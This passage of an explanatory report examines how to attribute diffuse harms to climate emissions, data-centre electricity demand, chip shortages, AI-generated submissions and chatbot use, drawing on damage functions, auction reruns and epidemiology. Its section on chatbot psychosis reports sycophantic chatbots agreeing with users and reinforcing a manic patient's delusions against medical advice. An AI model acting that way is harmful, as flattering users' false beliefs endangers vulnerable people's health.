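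Callahan and Mankin also leave out the benefits of fossil energy. They acknowledge that it has produced "immense prosperity" but point out that customers have already paid the companies for the energy. They add that a drug's benefits do not excuse a manufacturer who fails to warn patients about its side effects. The omission fits their counterfactual, in which Chevron in effect sold the same oil but captured the emissions. Working out whether the world was better off with Chevron would require a different calculation, one that includes the income people earned by using its fuel.

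### Damage functions and their critics

Unlike the climate model, which uses physics that scientists can test in a laboratory, the damage function uses a statistical relationship between past weather and past income. That relationship is easy to get wrong because heat explains only a little of the variation in economic growth.

The best-known recent failure is a damage function whose paper was retracted over errors. Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) published it in *Nature* in April 2024, projecting a 19% loss of global income by mid-century. It became a standard reference for central banks, according to Bloomberg's *Climate Study Widely Used by Central Banks Retracted Over Errors* (2025).

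Tom Bearpark, Dylan Hogan and Solomon Hsiang checked the result by removing one country at a time from the data. Most removals made little difference, the Daily Herald reports, but removing Uzbekistan cut the projected loss from 19% to 6% for 2050 and from 62% to 23% for 2100, according to EHN's *Data glitch in Uzbek GDP skews major climate damage forecast*. The cause was a currency conversion error in the Uzbek figures for 1995–1999, which created a false jump in income between 1999 and 2000, as PIK's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025) explains.

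The other main criticism concerns how much information the data contain. Kotz and colleagues divided countries into about 20 regions each, which gave them far more observations than earlier researchers had. Schötz (2025), in *Matters Arising*, points out that this helps only if the regions are largely independent. If every region of a country were a perfect copy of the others, splitting the country up would add nothing. Schötz examined the part of growth that the model left unexplained and found an average correlation of 0.65 between regions of the same country. For a simple average, 20 regions with that correlation are worth about as much as 1.5 independent ones:

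20 / (1 + 19 × 0.65) ≈ 1.5

Kotz and colleagues treated the regions as independent, which made their margins of error much too narrow. They found that damages under high and low emissions would become distinguishable in 2049. When Schötz accounted for the correlation between regions, that date moved beyond 2100, and average temperature no longer had a statistically significant effect on economic growth.

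Kotz and colleagues told Retraction Watch (2025) that they broadly agreed with the critics. They corrected the Uzbek data, added statistical controls and allowed for correlation between regions up to 500 kilometres apart. The projected loss fell from 19% to 17%, and its likely range widened from 11–29% to 6–31%. PIK justifies the 500-kilometre limit by saying that correlation was very low beyond it. That is hard to reconcile with Schötz's finding that, in the original model, regions of the same country more than 1,000 kilometres apart were as closely correlated as near neighbours. The new controls may explain some of the difference. According to PIK's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025), *Nature* decided the changes went beyond a correction, and Kotz and colleagues retracted the paper in December 2025, saying they would resubmit it.

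Critics and defenders disagree about how much this matters. Pielke (2025), in *Too Big to Fail*, calls the damage function "fatally flawed" and says that with correct Uzbek data its projected losses are statistically indistinguishable from zero. PIK replies that other studies, including some by the critics, also find substantial damage. EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken* argues that a dispute about the true figure does not remove the threat. That argument is reasonable for a government deciding whether to cut emissions, which may need to know only that the damage is large, but it is weaker for anyone seeking compensation from Chevron, because the disputed function directly determines the amount.

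The retraction does not overturn Callahan and Mankin's estimates, which use a different damage function. They also apply it to roughly the same decades they estimated it from, while Kotz and colleagues projected far into the future. Callahan and Mankin had already excluded Uzbekistan when they reconstructed regional incomes, because its regional figures did not fit its national ones. But Schötz's criticism could apply to any damage function that economists estimate from regions within countries. The width of Callahan and Mankin's ranges depends partly on whether their resampling keeps each country's regions together.

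### Which links have a counterpart for AI

Researchers could use every step of this method unchanged for the carbon dioxide from AI's electricity. If a developer's data centres had emitted 10 million tonnes, they would have warmed the planet by about 0.0000045°C, and researchers could use the same heat patterns and damage function to estimate the resulting harm.

Some of these links have rough equivalents for AI's effects on jobs and public debate. Counts of AI use could take the place of emissions. Exposure scores resemble pattern scaling, since both indicate where a general change will have the most effect. But Callahan and Mankin's patterns come from simulations with and without human influence, whereas an exposure score usually reflects a judgement about which tasks AI could do. Economists can estimate something like a damage function by comparing employment in more and less exposed occupations.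 They would face Schötz's problem, because employers in the same industry hire and fire at the same time, so a million payroll records may contain far fewer than a million independent pieces of evidence.

Research on AI's social harms has no equivalent of the climate models that connect a company's emissions to damage. Climate scientists can simulate a world without Chevron's emissions because carbon dioxide traps heat by the same physics whether Chevron exists or not. No such law determines how many junior jobs disappear for every billion tokens, or how far a thousand AI-written articles shift an election. People also react to the change, for example when readers stop trusting a website. Economists can simulate a labour market, but they have to set the important quantities using the same kinds of employment records they are trying to explain, so there would be little independent evidence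 for their simulated world without AI.

Statistical models used in place of a physical model may disagree about the effect of warming, even when they predict events about equally well. In *Validity in machine learning for extreme event attribution*, Chou, Zeger and Huynh (2025) trained five machine-learning models on 17,910 days of fires in California to predict when a fire would grow by more than 10,000 acres in a day. They then lowered the temperatures to pre-industrial levels to see how the predictions changed. The models were about equally accurate, but on 42% of the days when fires did grow that fast, they disagreed about whether warming had made the growth more or less likely.

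The models' totals were much closer. In every model, warming had increased the overall risk, by a factor of between 1.22 and 1.40, or a FAR of 18% to 29%. Chou and colleagues therefore recommend estimating the effect on many events together, and warn that in a lawsuit over a single fire, each side could choose the model that favored its case. Similarly, an estimate of AI's effect on a whole workforce could be fairly consistent whoever did the analysis, even if the estimate for one employer's vacancies was not.

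The start date would matter less for AI, since the candidates span years instead of more than a century. AI's benefits are harder to set aside. Callahan and Mankin can imagine Chevron's oil without its carbon dioxide because the warming is a side effect of the fuel. But when an employer buys software instead of hiring a graduate, the employer saves the wage that the graduate loses, so a counterfactual that removes the loss also removes the saving.

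## Electricity, chips, capital and staff time diverted by AI

AI can also do harm by using up resources that other people need, such as power stations, memory chips, investors' money and volunteers' working hours. An official watchdog in the eastern United States recalculates the results of electricity auctions with data centres removed and publishes the difference in dollars. This counterfactual is almost as explicit as Callahan and Mankin's, which removes Chevron's emissions.

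### Rerunning an auction without data centres

PJM Interconnection, the largest US grid operator, serves about 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, DC. Customers pay for the electricity they use and also pay power plants for capacity, a promise to be available when demand peaks. PJM buys most of this capacity in auctions, normally three years ahead, for a "delivery year" that begins in June. The auctions are meant to reach a target level of reserves at the lowest cost, according to PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026).

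PJM first forecasts peak demand and adds a safety margin. Power plants then offer capacity at a price, and PJM accepts the cheapest offers first until it has enough. The last offer it needs sets the price for everyone. (PJM's demand curve slopes, so it buys slightly less when capacity is expensive.)

A small increase in demand can therefore have a large effect on the bill. Suppose PJM needs 100 units, and plants offer 90 of them for $100 or less each and the last ten for $300 each. Every plant receives $300 per unit, so the bill is $30,000. If data centres use ten of the units, removing them lowers the price to $100 and the bill to $9,000. Data centres make up a tenth of demand in this example but account for 70% of the bill, mainly because they raise the price of the 90 units everyone else needs.

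Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, does this leave-one-out calculation for the real auctions by removing data centres from the demand forecast, reapplying the pricing rule and comparing the two bills. Its *Market Monitor Report* (2025) first found that data centres had added $9.3 billion to the 2025/26 bill, an increase of 174%. Its *2025 State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026) covers the next two auctions, and its *Market Monitor Report* (2026) adds the one held in the summer of 2026. The clearing prices, in dollars per megawatt (MW) of capacity per day, come from *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026), which the state of New Jersey published.

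| Delivery year | Data centre demand in the forecast (MW) | Price per MW-day | Total bill | Due to data centres | Share of bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025/26 | 7,927 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion | 64% |
| 2026/27 | 11,993 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion | 45% |
| 2027/28 | 17,071 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion | 40% |
| 2028/29 | 21,470 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion | 38% |

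Over the four auctions, data centres account for $29.4 billion, or 46% of the total.

The part of the bill attributable to data centres fell while their forecast demand nearly tripled. One reason is that the bill without them rose from about $5.4 billion to $10.1 billion, so other causes also raised the total. The other reason is a price cap, without which Monitoring Analytics estimates the 2027/28 bill would have been $9.9 billion higher. PJM (2026) announced that the latest auction cleared at the cap and still left the grid 6,831 MW short of its reliability requirement. The cap spares customers some of the cost but leaves them with a greater risk of blackouts, which the dollar figures don't include.

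### Why the rerun works, and what it holds fixed

PJM sets its prices with a written rule, so Monitoring Analytics can recompute them for a different level of demand, much as a climate scientist reruns a model, but with less doubt about the equations. It doesn't have to infer the effect of demand on price from past data, the step that caused problems for the damage functions for extreme heat.

The rerun assumes that power plants would have made the same offers without data centres. It may overstate the effect, because lower prices might have led owners to close more old plants, which would have pushed the price back up. High prices have so far attracted little new capacity. According to Power Magazine, only 525 MW of new or upgraded capacity cleared in the latest auction, down from 2,668 MW two auctions earlier.

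Other people blame PJM's own rules. The price rose from $28.92 to $269.92 in a single auction, while PJM was also changing how it models risk and how much capacity it credits to each plant. When Monitoring Analytics criticised those changes, PJM (2024) replied that the monitor's own earlier recommendations would have raised the price to the cap. Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) estimate in *Full of Cold Air* that errors in PJM's model cost residents $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. They work at SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on power plants and data centres, and spent six months reconstructing a PJM study that they describe as a black box.

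Both explanations could be largely right, because when a price spike requires two causes, their shares can add up to more than 100%. But Boswall and colleagues' estimate is harder to check because it depends on how well they reconstructed the model.

Leave-one-out also gives an odd answer for a single company. Suppose one firm had withdrawn 2,000 MW of planned data centres before the latest auction. PJM would still have been thousands of megawatts short, so it would probably have accepted the same plants at the same capped price. By this test, neither the firm nor any of its rivals individually added anything to the bill, although together they added $6.3 billion. Carbon emissions don't raise this problem because their effects are additive.

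### Who pays, and how much of it is AI

Much of the cost comes from data centres that do not exist yet. They accounted for about $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion in the 2027/28 auction, according to the trade publication Utility Dive. PJM has to buy capacity for the demand it expects, and its customers pay for that capacity even if the data centres never open. In November 2026, state ratepayer advocates and the monitor asked PJM to delay its December auction until it had cut data centres from the forecast (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*).

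Data centres that do open pay part of the bill themselves. They make up roughly an eighth of the peak demand PJM expects for 2028. If they pay an eighth of the $16.4 billion, other customers pay about $14.3 billion, compared with $10.1 billion in the rerun. The extra cost to those customers is then about $4 billion, less than the published $6.3 billion. That money goes to the owners of power plants, so society as a whole loses less than those customers do.

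None of these figures isolates AI, because data centres also stream films, process bank payments and store photographs. Forecasters rely on assumptions to estimate AI's share. Charles River Associates (2026), a consulting firm that reviewed the forecast methods for PJM, assumes that people will take up AI about as fast as Americans took up the internet. It therefore projects that the computing needed to run AI models will grow by 75% a year at first and by 6% a year after 2032. Even a reliable figure for AI's share of data centre electricity would not show how much of the cost is due to AI. If AI used half the electricity, removing it might lower the bill by much more or much less than half of $6.3 billion, depending on the resulting price.

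### Why average prices can point the other way

In 2025, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the Brattle Group, a consulting firm, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They compared retail electricity prices across US states from 2019 to 2024 and found that states with faster growth in demand tended to have smaller price increases, or even falling prices after inflation. A utility has to pay for its poles and wires however much power it sells, so extra sales spread that cost over more kilowatt-hours.

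The two results are compatible because they measure different things. The state comparison ends in 2024, before the first of the table's four delivery years began. It covers all growth in demand, including in places with spare power, whereas PJM is short of capacity. It also looks at the whole retail price, and capacity is only part of that. According to Monitoring Analytics, data centres' effect on capacity charges in the first half of 2026 was $11.11 of a wholesale price of $114.50 per megawatt-hour, or 9.7%. The retail price also includes the cost of local wires.

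The state comparison would have missed much of the PJM effect even if it had covered the right years. A data centre in Virginia raises the capacity price in New Jersey too, because both states buy in the same auction. A difference-in-differences comparison between a state with many data centres and a neighbour with few subtracts the increase they share.

PJM's wholesale price rose by half between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. About three-fifths of the increase came from energy costs, which the rerun does not cover. Joseph Bowring, the president of Monitoring Analytics, told Utility Dive that data centres raise energy and transmission costs as well. Fuel prices and weather also affect those costs. In 2025, fuel and other consumables accounted for 58.5% of the rise in PJM's energy price. A household whose bill has gone up by a fifth therefore can't assume that data centres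 caused the whole increase, although the capacity figures alone would probably understate their share.

### Memory chips

The price of computer memory also rose steeply from the second half of 2025, and AI again seems the likely cause. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory, which takes up roughly three times as much factory capacity per bit as the ordinary memory in laptops and phones. Three companies, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, make most of the world's supply. In December 2025 Micron said it would stop selling memory to consumers under its Crucial brand, citing demand from AI data centres. The market research firm TrendForce forecast in January 2026 that contract prices for ordinary memory would rise by 55–60% in a single quarter.

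Micron's announcement is good evidence of general causation, since a supplier described moving its output from consumers to AI. AI's share of the price rise is much harder to work out than in PJM's case. Memory makers negotiate most sales privately, with no published rule for turning offers into a price. They had also cut production after a slump in 2023, and some buyers stockpiled chips once prices began to climb.

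An economist would have to estimate how strongly buyers and sellers respond to price, using an approximation such as:

price rise ≈ extra demand / (response of supply + response of demand)

The effect of AI on price depends on how much supply rises and demand falls, in percentage terms, when the price rises by 1%. If AI adds 10% to demand, the price rises by about 50% if these two responses sum to 0.2, and by about 25% if they sum to 0.4. Both values are plausible over a few months, when no one can build a new factory, so the estimated harm could double depending on which value is assumed, even if the facts about AI are the same.

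### When investment counts as waste

Critics of the AI boom also argue that it diverts money from better uses. Early in 2026, Amazon planned capital spending of about $200 billion for the year, Alphabet $175–185 billion and Meta $115–135 billion. All three later raised their plans. Not all of this spending is for AI, since Amazon, for example, also builds warehouses.

Spending on AI is a misallocation only if the same resources would have produced more value elsewhere. Judging this requires an estimate of how they would otherwise have been used. Without AI, Amazon might have built more warehouses or returned cash to shareholders, who would then have invested it in something else. It would probably not have built hospitals, so using obvious benchmarks like hospitals is too generous to the critics.

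There are still good reasons to expect overspending. Each company hopes partly to take customers from its rivals, which is no gain to society, so investing can make sense for every company even when the total spending exceeds the overall benefit. Chip makers have invested in companies that buy their chips, which can make demand look more independent than it is. AI processors also become outdated within a few years, so a company that builds too early can't simply wait for customers to arrive.

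Defenders can reply that the largest investors know more about demand than their critics do and mostly risk their own shareholders' money. Cloud companies have repeatedly reported more orders than they had the capacity to serve, which would be unlikely if they were building data centers that sat idle. Their customers may also be overestimating AI, but a business's continued monthly payments for a coding assistant are better evidence of the tool's value than a forecast is.

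The telecoms boom around 2000 shows how judgements about whether an investment was wasteful can change with time. US companies laid enormous lengths of fibre-optic cable, and most of it was still unused when the industry collapsed. Global Crossing and WorldCom both filed for bankruptcy in 2002. The investment looked like a waste that year, but by 2015 it looked useful because the cheap spare capacity had come to carry streaming video and cloud computing.

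That later use does not show that the money was well spent. At an interest rate of 7%, a dollar of cable that lies unused for eight years has to be worth $1.72 at the end to justify the wait, and builders could have laid much of it later. Some people also saw the problem at the time. WorldCom's subsidiary UUNET had encouraged the belief that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing more than twelvefold a year. Before the crash, Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko of AT&T Labs examined the available data and found that traffic was only about doubling each year.

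The closest equivalent for AI would be figures on how much of the installed computing capacity paying customers use and at what price, but companies publish little of this. If too much capacity were idle, fibre would be a poor guide to what could be recovered, because the buildings and grid connections would keep their value for decades but the chips would not. On present evidence, the claim that AI investment is a misallocation is a forecast about demand, and nobody can yet quantify the harm.

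### Hours spent sorting AI-generated material

Lost working time is smaller in scale but easier to trace, because the person who loses it often knows the cause. Daniel Stenberg leads development of curl, a free data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices. In July 2025 he wrote that about a fifth of the security reports curl had received that year were "AI slop", and that only about 5% of all reports had identified a real vulnerability. Each report occupied three or four people for half an hour to three hours, a total of 1.5 to 12 hours of work, even though a chatbot may have written the report in a minute.

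In January 2026 curl stopped paying rewards for security reports, hoping to remove the incentive to send bad ones. The rewards were partly to blame, since people had sent curl worthless reports for money before chatbots existed. Stenberg, curl's lead developer, also had to judge from the text whether AI had written a report. AI tools have also helped curl. In September 2025 the security researcher Joshua Rogers used several to find dozens of genuine bugs, which Stenberg's team fixed. An estimate of the net harm would have to subtract the value of those fixes from the hours lost to bad reports, and the same few maintainers handle both kinds of report.

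The numbers are larger in academic peer review, but the evidence of lost time is weaker. Pangram Labs ran its detector on the papers and reviews submitted to ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. It classed about 21% of nearly 76,000 reviews as wholly AI-generated, along with 199 of about 19,500 papers. At an average of 3.9 reviews per paper, those 199 papers received about 780 reviews. If each review took four hours, they used around 3,100 hours of experts' time, though AI presumably wrote some of those reviews too. An AI-generated review saves the reviewer time but may waste the authors' time, because they have to answer criticisms that nobody thought through.

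Papers that people wrote with some help from AI may also take up more of editors' time. Keigo Kusumegi and colleagues reported in *Science* in December 2025 that researchers who appeared to adopt language models went on to post substantially more manuscripts. More complex prose tended to go with better work among papers written without AI, but this relationship reversed among AI-assisted papers. Editors who once used good writing as a quick first filter would then have to read further into each submission, including those written without AI, and a count of AI-generated papers would not include that extra time.

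## How epidemiology assigns a share of cases to a cause

The maintainers of curl could often tell when AI had wasted an afternoon of their time, but a doctor usually can't tell what caused a patient's depression, because depression looks much the same whatever the cause. Epidemiologists, who study disease in whole populations, instead compare how often a disease occurs in people with and without a suspected cause. They can then estimate how many cases the cause accounts for, even though they can't say which ones.

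### From a relative risk to a share of cases

The relative risk (RR) is the risk of a disease among exposed people divided by the risk among unexposed people. In the 1950s, Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill found that people who smoked 10 to 20 cigarettes a day died of lung cancer at about ten times the rate of non-smokers, an RR of about 10. *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011), written for US judges, cites this finding.

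Suppose that 400 of 1,000 people use a chatbot every day, and that 15% of them become depressed within a year, against 10% of the other 600. The RR is 1.5, and each group has 60 cases. At the ordinary 10% risk, only 40 of the daily users would have become depressed, so the other 20 cases are attributable to the chatbot. The attributable fraction among the exposed is the share of their cases that would not have occurred without the exposure:

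(RR − 1)/RR = 0.5/1.5 = 1/3

The population attributable fraction is the same 20 cases as a share of all 120. If p is the proportion of people exposed, it equals:

p(RR − 1)/(1 + p(RR − 1)) = 0.2/1.2 = 1/6

Because the second formula includes p, a mild but widespread hazard can account for more cases than a severe but rare one. An exposure that multiplied the risk tenfold but reached only 1% of people would account for about 8% of cases, half as many as this invented chatbot.

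Climate scientists calculate the fraction of attributable risk with the first formula, but they compare simulated worlds instead of groups of people. The legal scholar Aisha Saad relies on this similarity in *Attribution for Climate Torts* (2023), where she argues that US courts have accepted epidemiological evidence about toxic substances since the 1970s and so have grounds to accept climate attribution too.

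Both fractions depend on an unstated assumption about how the exposure would disappear. Levine (2006) argues in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* that better data can't settle this, and that researchers must specify an intervention and its consequences. The number of cases prevented would depend, for example, on whether people who lost access to a chatbot called a friend or spent the same hours on social media.

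### When the shares add up to more than 100%

In 1979 Cuyler Hammond and colleagues published a study of lung cancer deaths among US insulation workers, many of whom smoked. *Asbestos, Smoking and Lung Cancer* gives the death rates as multiples of the rate for non-smokers who had not worked with asbestos:

| Group | Relative death rate |
|---|---|
| Neither exposure | 1 |
| Asbestos only | 5.17 |
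| Smoking only | 10.85 |
| Both | 53 |

Without asbestos, the rate for workers with both exposures would have been 10.85 instead of 53, so asbestos accounts for 80% of their deaths. Without smoking, the rate would have been 5.17, so smoking accounts for 90%, and the two shares add up to 170%.

Both shares are correct. Of the 53 units of risk, one is the background risk, about ten come from smoking alone and about four from asbestos alone. The remaining 38 arise only when the two occur together, so the calculation counts them toward both shares. In the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman's account of component causes, a person falls ill when a complete set of components is in place, and removing any one of them would have prevented that case. The loss of the junior post to tight money and an AI tool together has the same structure. Because a set can have many components, there is no upper limit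 on the sum of the shares.

The amount by which the shares together exceed 100% depends on how strongly the causes interact, which is hard to measure even for asbestos and tobacco. *Additive Synergism between Asbestos and Smoking in Lung Cancer Risk* pools 17 studies and finds a much weaker interaction than Hammond did. In the studies that followed people over time, the combined relative risks are 2.72 for asbestos, 6.42 for smoking and 8.90 for both, which gives shares of 28% for asbestos and 69% for smoking, or 97% in total. In the studies that compared patients with healthy people, the total is about 116%. *Exposure–Response Analyses of Asbestos and Lung Cancer Subtypes* finds that the results for men are consistent with the two risks multiplying, as they did in Hammond's data.

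Psychiatrists suspect a similar interaction when chatbot users develop delusions. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that a user's existing vulnerabilities combine with features of the chatbot, such as its tendency to agree with whatever the user believes (sycophancy). Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man in his 30s who had a drug-induced manic episode, during which a chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradicted medical advice. If some of the harm required both the drug and the chatbot, each accounts for all of that harm.

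### From an association to a cause

The formulas give an attributable fraction for any association, even a spurious one. People who carry cigarette lighters get more lung cancer than people who don't, so a careless analyst could attribute most of the carriers' cases to the lighters. Green and colleagues stress that "attributable" does not necessarily mean "caused by".

In 1965 Hill listed nine things to consider before concluding that an association is causal. The association between smoking and lung cancer meets most of them. It is strong, and researchers find it in many populations. Smoking comes before the disease, and the risk rises with the number of cigarettes and falls in people who quit. Hill also asked whether there was a plausible biological mechanism, whether a causal reading fitted the other known facts, whether similar exposures had similar effects, and whether the exposure was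 tied to one particular disease. Smoking does not meet the last of these, because it causes many diseases. Each item matters because it makes some rival explanation harder to believe, and Hill did not set a number of items that an association had to meet.

Confounding is a less plausible explanation for a strong association than for a weak one. In 1959 Jerome Cornfield and colleagues pointed out that a confounder could fully explain a tenfold risk only if it was at least ten times as common among smokers as among non-smokers, and nobody could find one that was. To explain a relative risk of 1.2, a confounder needs to be only 1.2 times as common among the exposed, and dozens of ordinary differences between people are that large. Green and colleagues cite several epidemiologists who hesitate to infer causation from any relative risk below 2 or even 3. This makes causation harder to establish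 for diffuse harms, which are likely to involve small increases in risk for large numbers of people.

### Whether the cause harmed a particular person

Epidemiologists estimate general causation, which is whether an exposure can cause a disease, but someone who sues must also prove specific causation, usually by showing that the exposure more likely than not caused their own illness. Some US courts connect the two with a doubling-of-risk rule. If the relative risk (the risk among exposed people divided by the risk among unexposed people) is above 2, more than half the cases among exposed people are attributable to the exposure, and the court infers that it probably caused this person's illness.

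Green and colleagues explain that this works only if the claimant resembles the people in the study. An average RR of 1.5 might combine a fivefold risk for a vulnerable tenth of the population with a 1.1-fold risk for everyone else. The attributable fraction would then be 80% in the vulnerable group and 9% in the rest. Evidence about the individual can also change the probability that the exposure caused the illness. If genes account for half of the background cases and a test rules them out for one patient, an RR just above 1.5 makes the exposure the more likely cause.

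The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins made a more basic objection in 1988. Suppose 15 of 100 exposed people fall ill within ten years, against 10 of 100 unexposed people. The attributable fraction is a third, which suggests that the exposure harmed five of the 15. But it might also have made the other ten fall ill years earlier. Then it harmed all 15, and the probability that it harmed any one of them is 100%. The number of cases after ten years is the same either way, so it doesn't determine the probability of causation.

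*Causal models in epidemiology* concludes that the standard formulas generally underestimate, by an unknown amount, the share of cases in which the exposure played a part. *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a smoking case in South Korea's Supreme Court, treats the attributable fraction as a lower bound on the probability of causation, provided nothing marks the claimant as unusual. This seems the fairest use of the numbers, and it means that an RR above 2 helps the claimant but an RR below 2 does little to help the defendant. *Epidemiological evidence in proof of specific causation* also argues that proof does not require an RR above 2. But bringing an illness forward is usually a smaller harm than causing it outright, and Green and colleagues note that the compensation should be smaller too.

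### Social media and teenagers

The nearest precedent for AI is the long argument over whether social media damages teenagers' mental health. The share of US teenagers reporting a major depressive episode roughly doubled in the 2010s, as smartphones and social media spread. Two trends rising together are weak evidence that one caused the other, so researchers have looked for differences between individuals.

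Most studies of teenagers' screen use and mood have used surveys that ask about both at the same time. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski (2019) analysed data on more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being. Sceptics such as the psychologist Candice Odgers think associations this small cannot account for the rise in depression. They add that unhappiness may lead teenagers to go online more.

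The 0.4% sounds smaller than it is. It corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06. If a fifth of teenagers are heavy users and 15% of all teenagers are depressed, that correlation means 19.5% of heavy users are depressed, compared with 13.9% of the others. The RR is then 1.4 and the population attributable fraction about 7.5%. If the association were causal, heavy use would account for many cases of depression among teenagers, but far too few to explain a doubling.

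Researchers have followed the same people over time to see whether social media use or low mood comes first. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small number of these studies suggest social media use may precede low mood. It also cites an analysis of pooled studies that found no benefit from giving up social media, and two randomised trials in which a short break helped very modestly.

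Facebook opened to some US colleges earlier than others between 2004 and 2006. The economists Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin (2022) used these different dates in a difference-in-differences comparison and found that Facebook's arrival worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. That is a small shift for a typical student, but the study is better evidence of causation than a survey because students did not choose when Facebook reached their college.

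Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist who blames social media for much of the decline, argues that trials on individuals are bound to understate the harm. A girl who quits while her friends stay online loses their company and gains little, whereas she might gain a lot if they all quit together. The college study partly supports this, since it measured the effect on whole campuses, including students who never joined. Sceptics can reply that the Facebook of 2005 was very unlike today's video apps, and that people could use Haidt's argument to dismiss any disappointing trial unless someone also tests it on whole groups. The evidence makes a small average harm plausible, and a larger one for some teenagers. Even after more than ten years of research, it does not support an agreed attributable fraction.

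### Chatbot users in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) gave no new percentages but reported more than 900 million weekly users. If the October percentages still held, about 630,000 people a week would show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.35 million would show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, with some people in both groups.

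Detection errors matter a great deal when the condition is this rare. Suppose that four users in 10,000 really show signs of psychosis, and that OpenAI's system detects three of them and wrongly flags 0.04% of everyone else. It would flag about seven users in 10,000, which matches the published rate, but four of the seven would be false alarms. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false alarms to find enough real cases, and warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

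Even exact percentages wouldn't be enough to calculate an attributable fraction, because there is no comparison group. People had psychotic episodes and suicidal thoughts long before chatbots existed, and some people who have them now describe them to ChatGPT. If 0.07% of users and 0.035% of similar non-users showed signs of psychosis in a given week, the RR would be 2, and half the users' cases would be attributable to ChatGPT. If the figure for non-users were also 0.07%, none would be. If it were 0.1%, users would be less likely than non-users to show such signs.

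Hospital records connect chatbots to harm more directly. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched clinical notes on 215,712 patients who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They found 28 patients (0.013%) whose chatbot use appeared to have worsened a psychosis. Aarhus University's *New research* describes a similar search of the records of nearly 54,000 Danish patients. It found 38 whose chatbot use seemed to have harmed them, with harms including worse delusions, suicidal thoughts and eating disorders. Both counts probably miss many cases, since clinicians who never ask about chatbot use can't record it.

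Bergson and colleagues say their 0.013% converges with OpenAI's figures, but the numbers measure different things. Their figure counts patients whose notes link a chatbot to worse symptoms over more than three years, while OpenAI's figures count users who show symptoms in a single week, whatever the cause. They also found that 24 of the 28 cases dated from after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model known for sycophancy. The timing fits a causal explanation, but that period made up more than half of the months they searched, and both chatbot use and doctors' awareness of it were growing. Bergson and colleagues say their design cannot establish causation.

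Seventeen of the 28 patients were having their first psychotic episode. A chatbot may have caused an illness that would otherwise never have appeared, or hastened one that would have developed anyway. Counting cases cannot distinguish between these possibilities, which is the problem Greenland and Robins described.

Perlis and colleagues did have a comparison group. They surveyed 20,847 US adults in spring 2025 and found at least moderate depression in 32.0% of daily AI users and 25.9% of everyone else. After adjusting for age, income and other characteristics, they report an odds ratio of 1.29. Because an odds ratio compares odds rather than risks, it exaggerates the RR when a condition is common, and here it corresponds to an RR of about 1.2. By the formulas, daily use accounts for a sixth of the daily users' cases and, since 10.3% of adults use AI daily, about 2% of all cases.

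Those fractions are hypothetical, because Perlis and colleagues stress that their results fit equally well with depression leading people to use AI. *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, another US survey, provides some evidence for that direction. It found that people with moderate to severe symptoms of depression or anxiety had 1.71 times the odds of using AI for mental health support. The survey by Perlis and colleagues also does not show a risk that rises with the dose, which is one of Hill's signs of a causal link. Compared with people who never used AI, daily users scored 1.08 points higher on a 27-point depression scale, while those who used it several times a day scored 0.86 points higher. The margins of error overlap, so this is not strong evidence against causation.

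"AI use" may also be too broad an exposure to have a single effect. *Beyond Frequency* finds no association between how often Chinese university students used generative AI and their symptoms of depression. When it separates uses by purpose, searching for information is associated with slightly fewer symptoms, and chat or companionship with slightly more. An exposure that harms some people and protects as many others has an RR of 1, so its attributable fraction is zero despite the harm.

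### Why AI strains the method

All these formulas require a group of unexposed people, and for AI that group is shrinking and becoming less typical. In Perlis and colleagues' survey, 54% of adults had never used AI. But people aged 65 and over had only about a quarter of the odds of daily use of those aged 18 to 24, and people with graduate degrees had about three times the odds of those who had not finished high school. As more people start using AI, those who still don't will probably differ from users in more ways, and estimates will depend more on statistical adjustment for those differences.

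Many people who never use a chatbot are still exposed to AI through the articles they read or the software that screens their job applications. Tobacco researchers had a similar problem because passive smoking gave some of the non-smokers in their comparison groups lung cancer. As in a difference-in-differences comparison, the estimate leaves out harm to the comparison group. If direct exposure multiplies the risk by 1.5 and indirect exposure multiplies everyone else's by 1.2, a researcher will measure a relative risk of 1.25. The attributable fraction among the directly exposed then appears to be 20% instead of 33%.

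The exposure also changes while researchers study it. Doll and Hill could follow smokers for years because a cigarette smoked in 1956 was much like one smoked in 1951, whereas the Vanderbilt records span several generations of ChatGPT. Bergson and colleagues cite simulations in which GPT-4o performed particularly badly in long conversations, while the later GPT-5.2 Instant was more likely to challenge delusional ideas. OpenAI estimates that its October 2025 update alone cut undesirable responses in difficult mental health conversations by 65%. That figure measures the chatbot's replies, not its users' health, but if it is even roughly right, an RR measured on GPT-4o would be a poor guide to the risk from later models.

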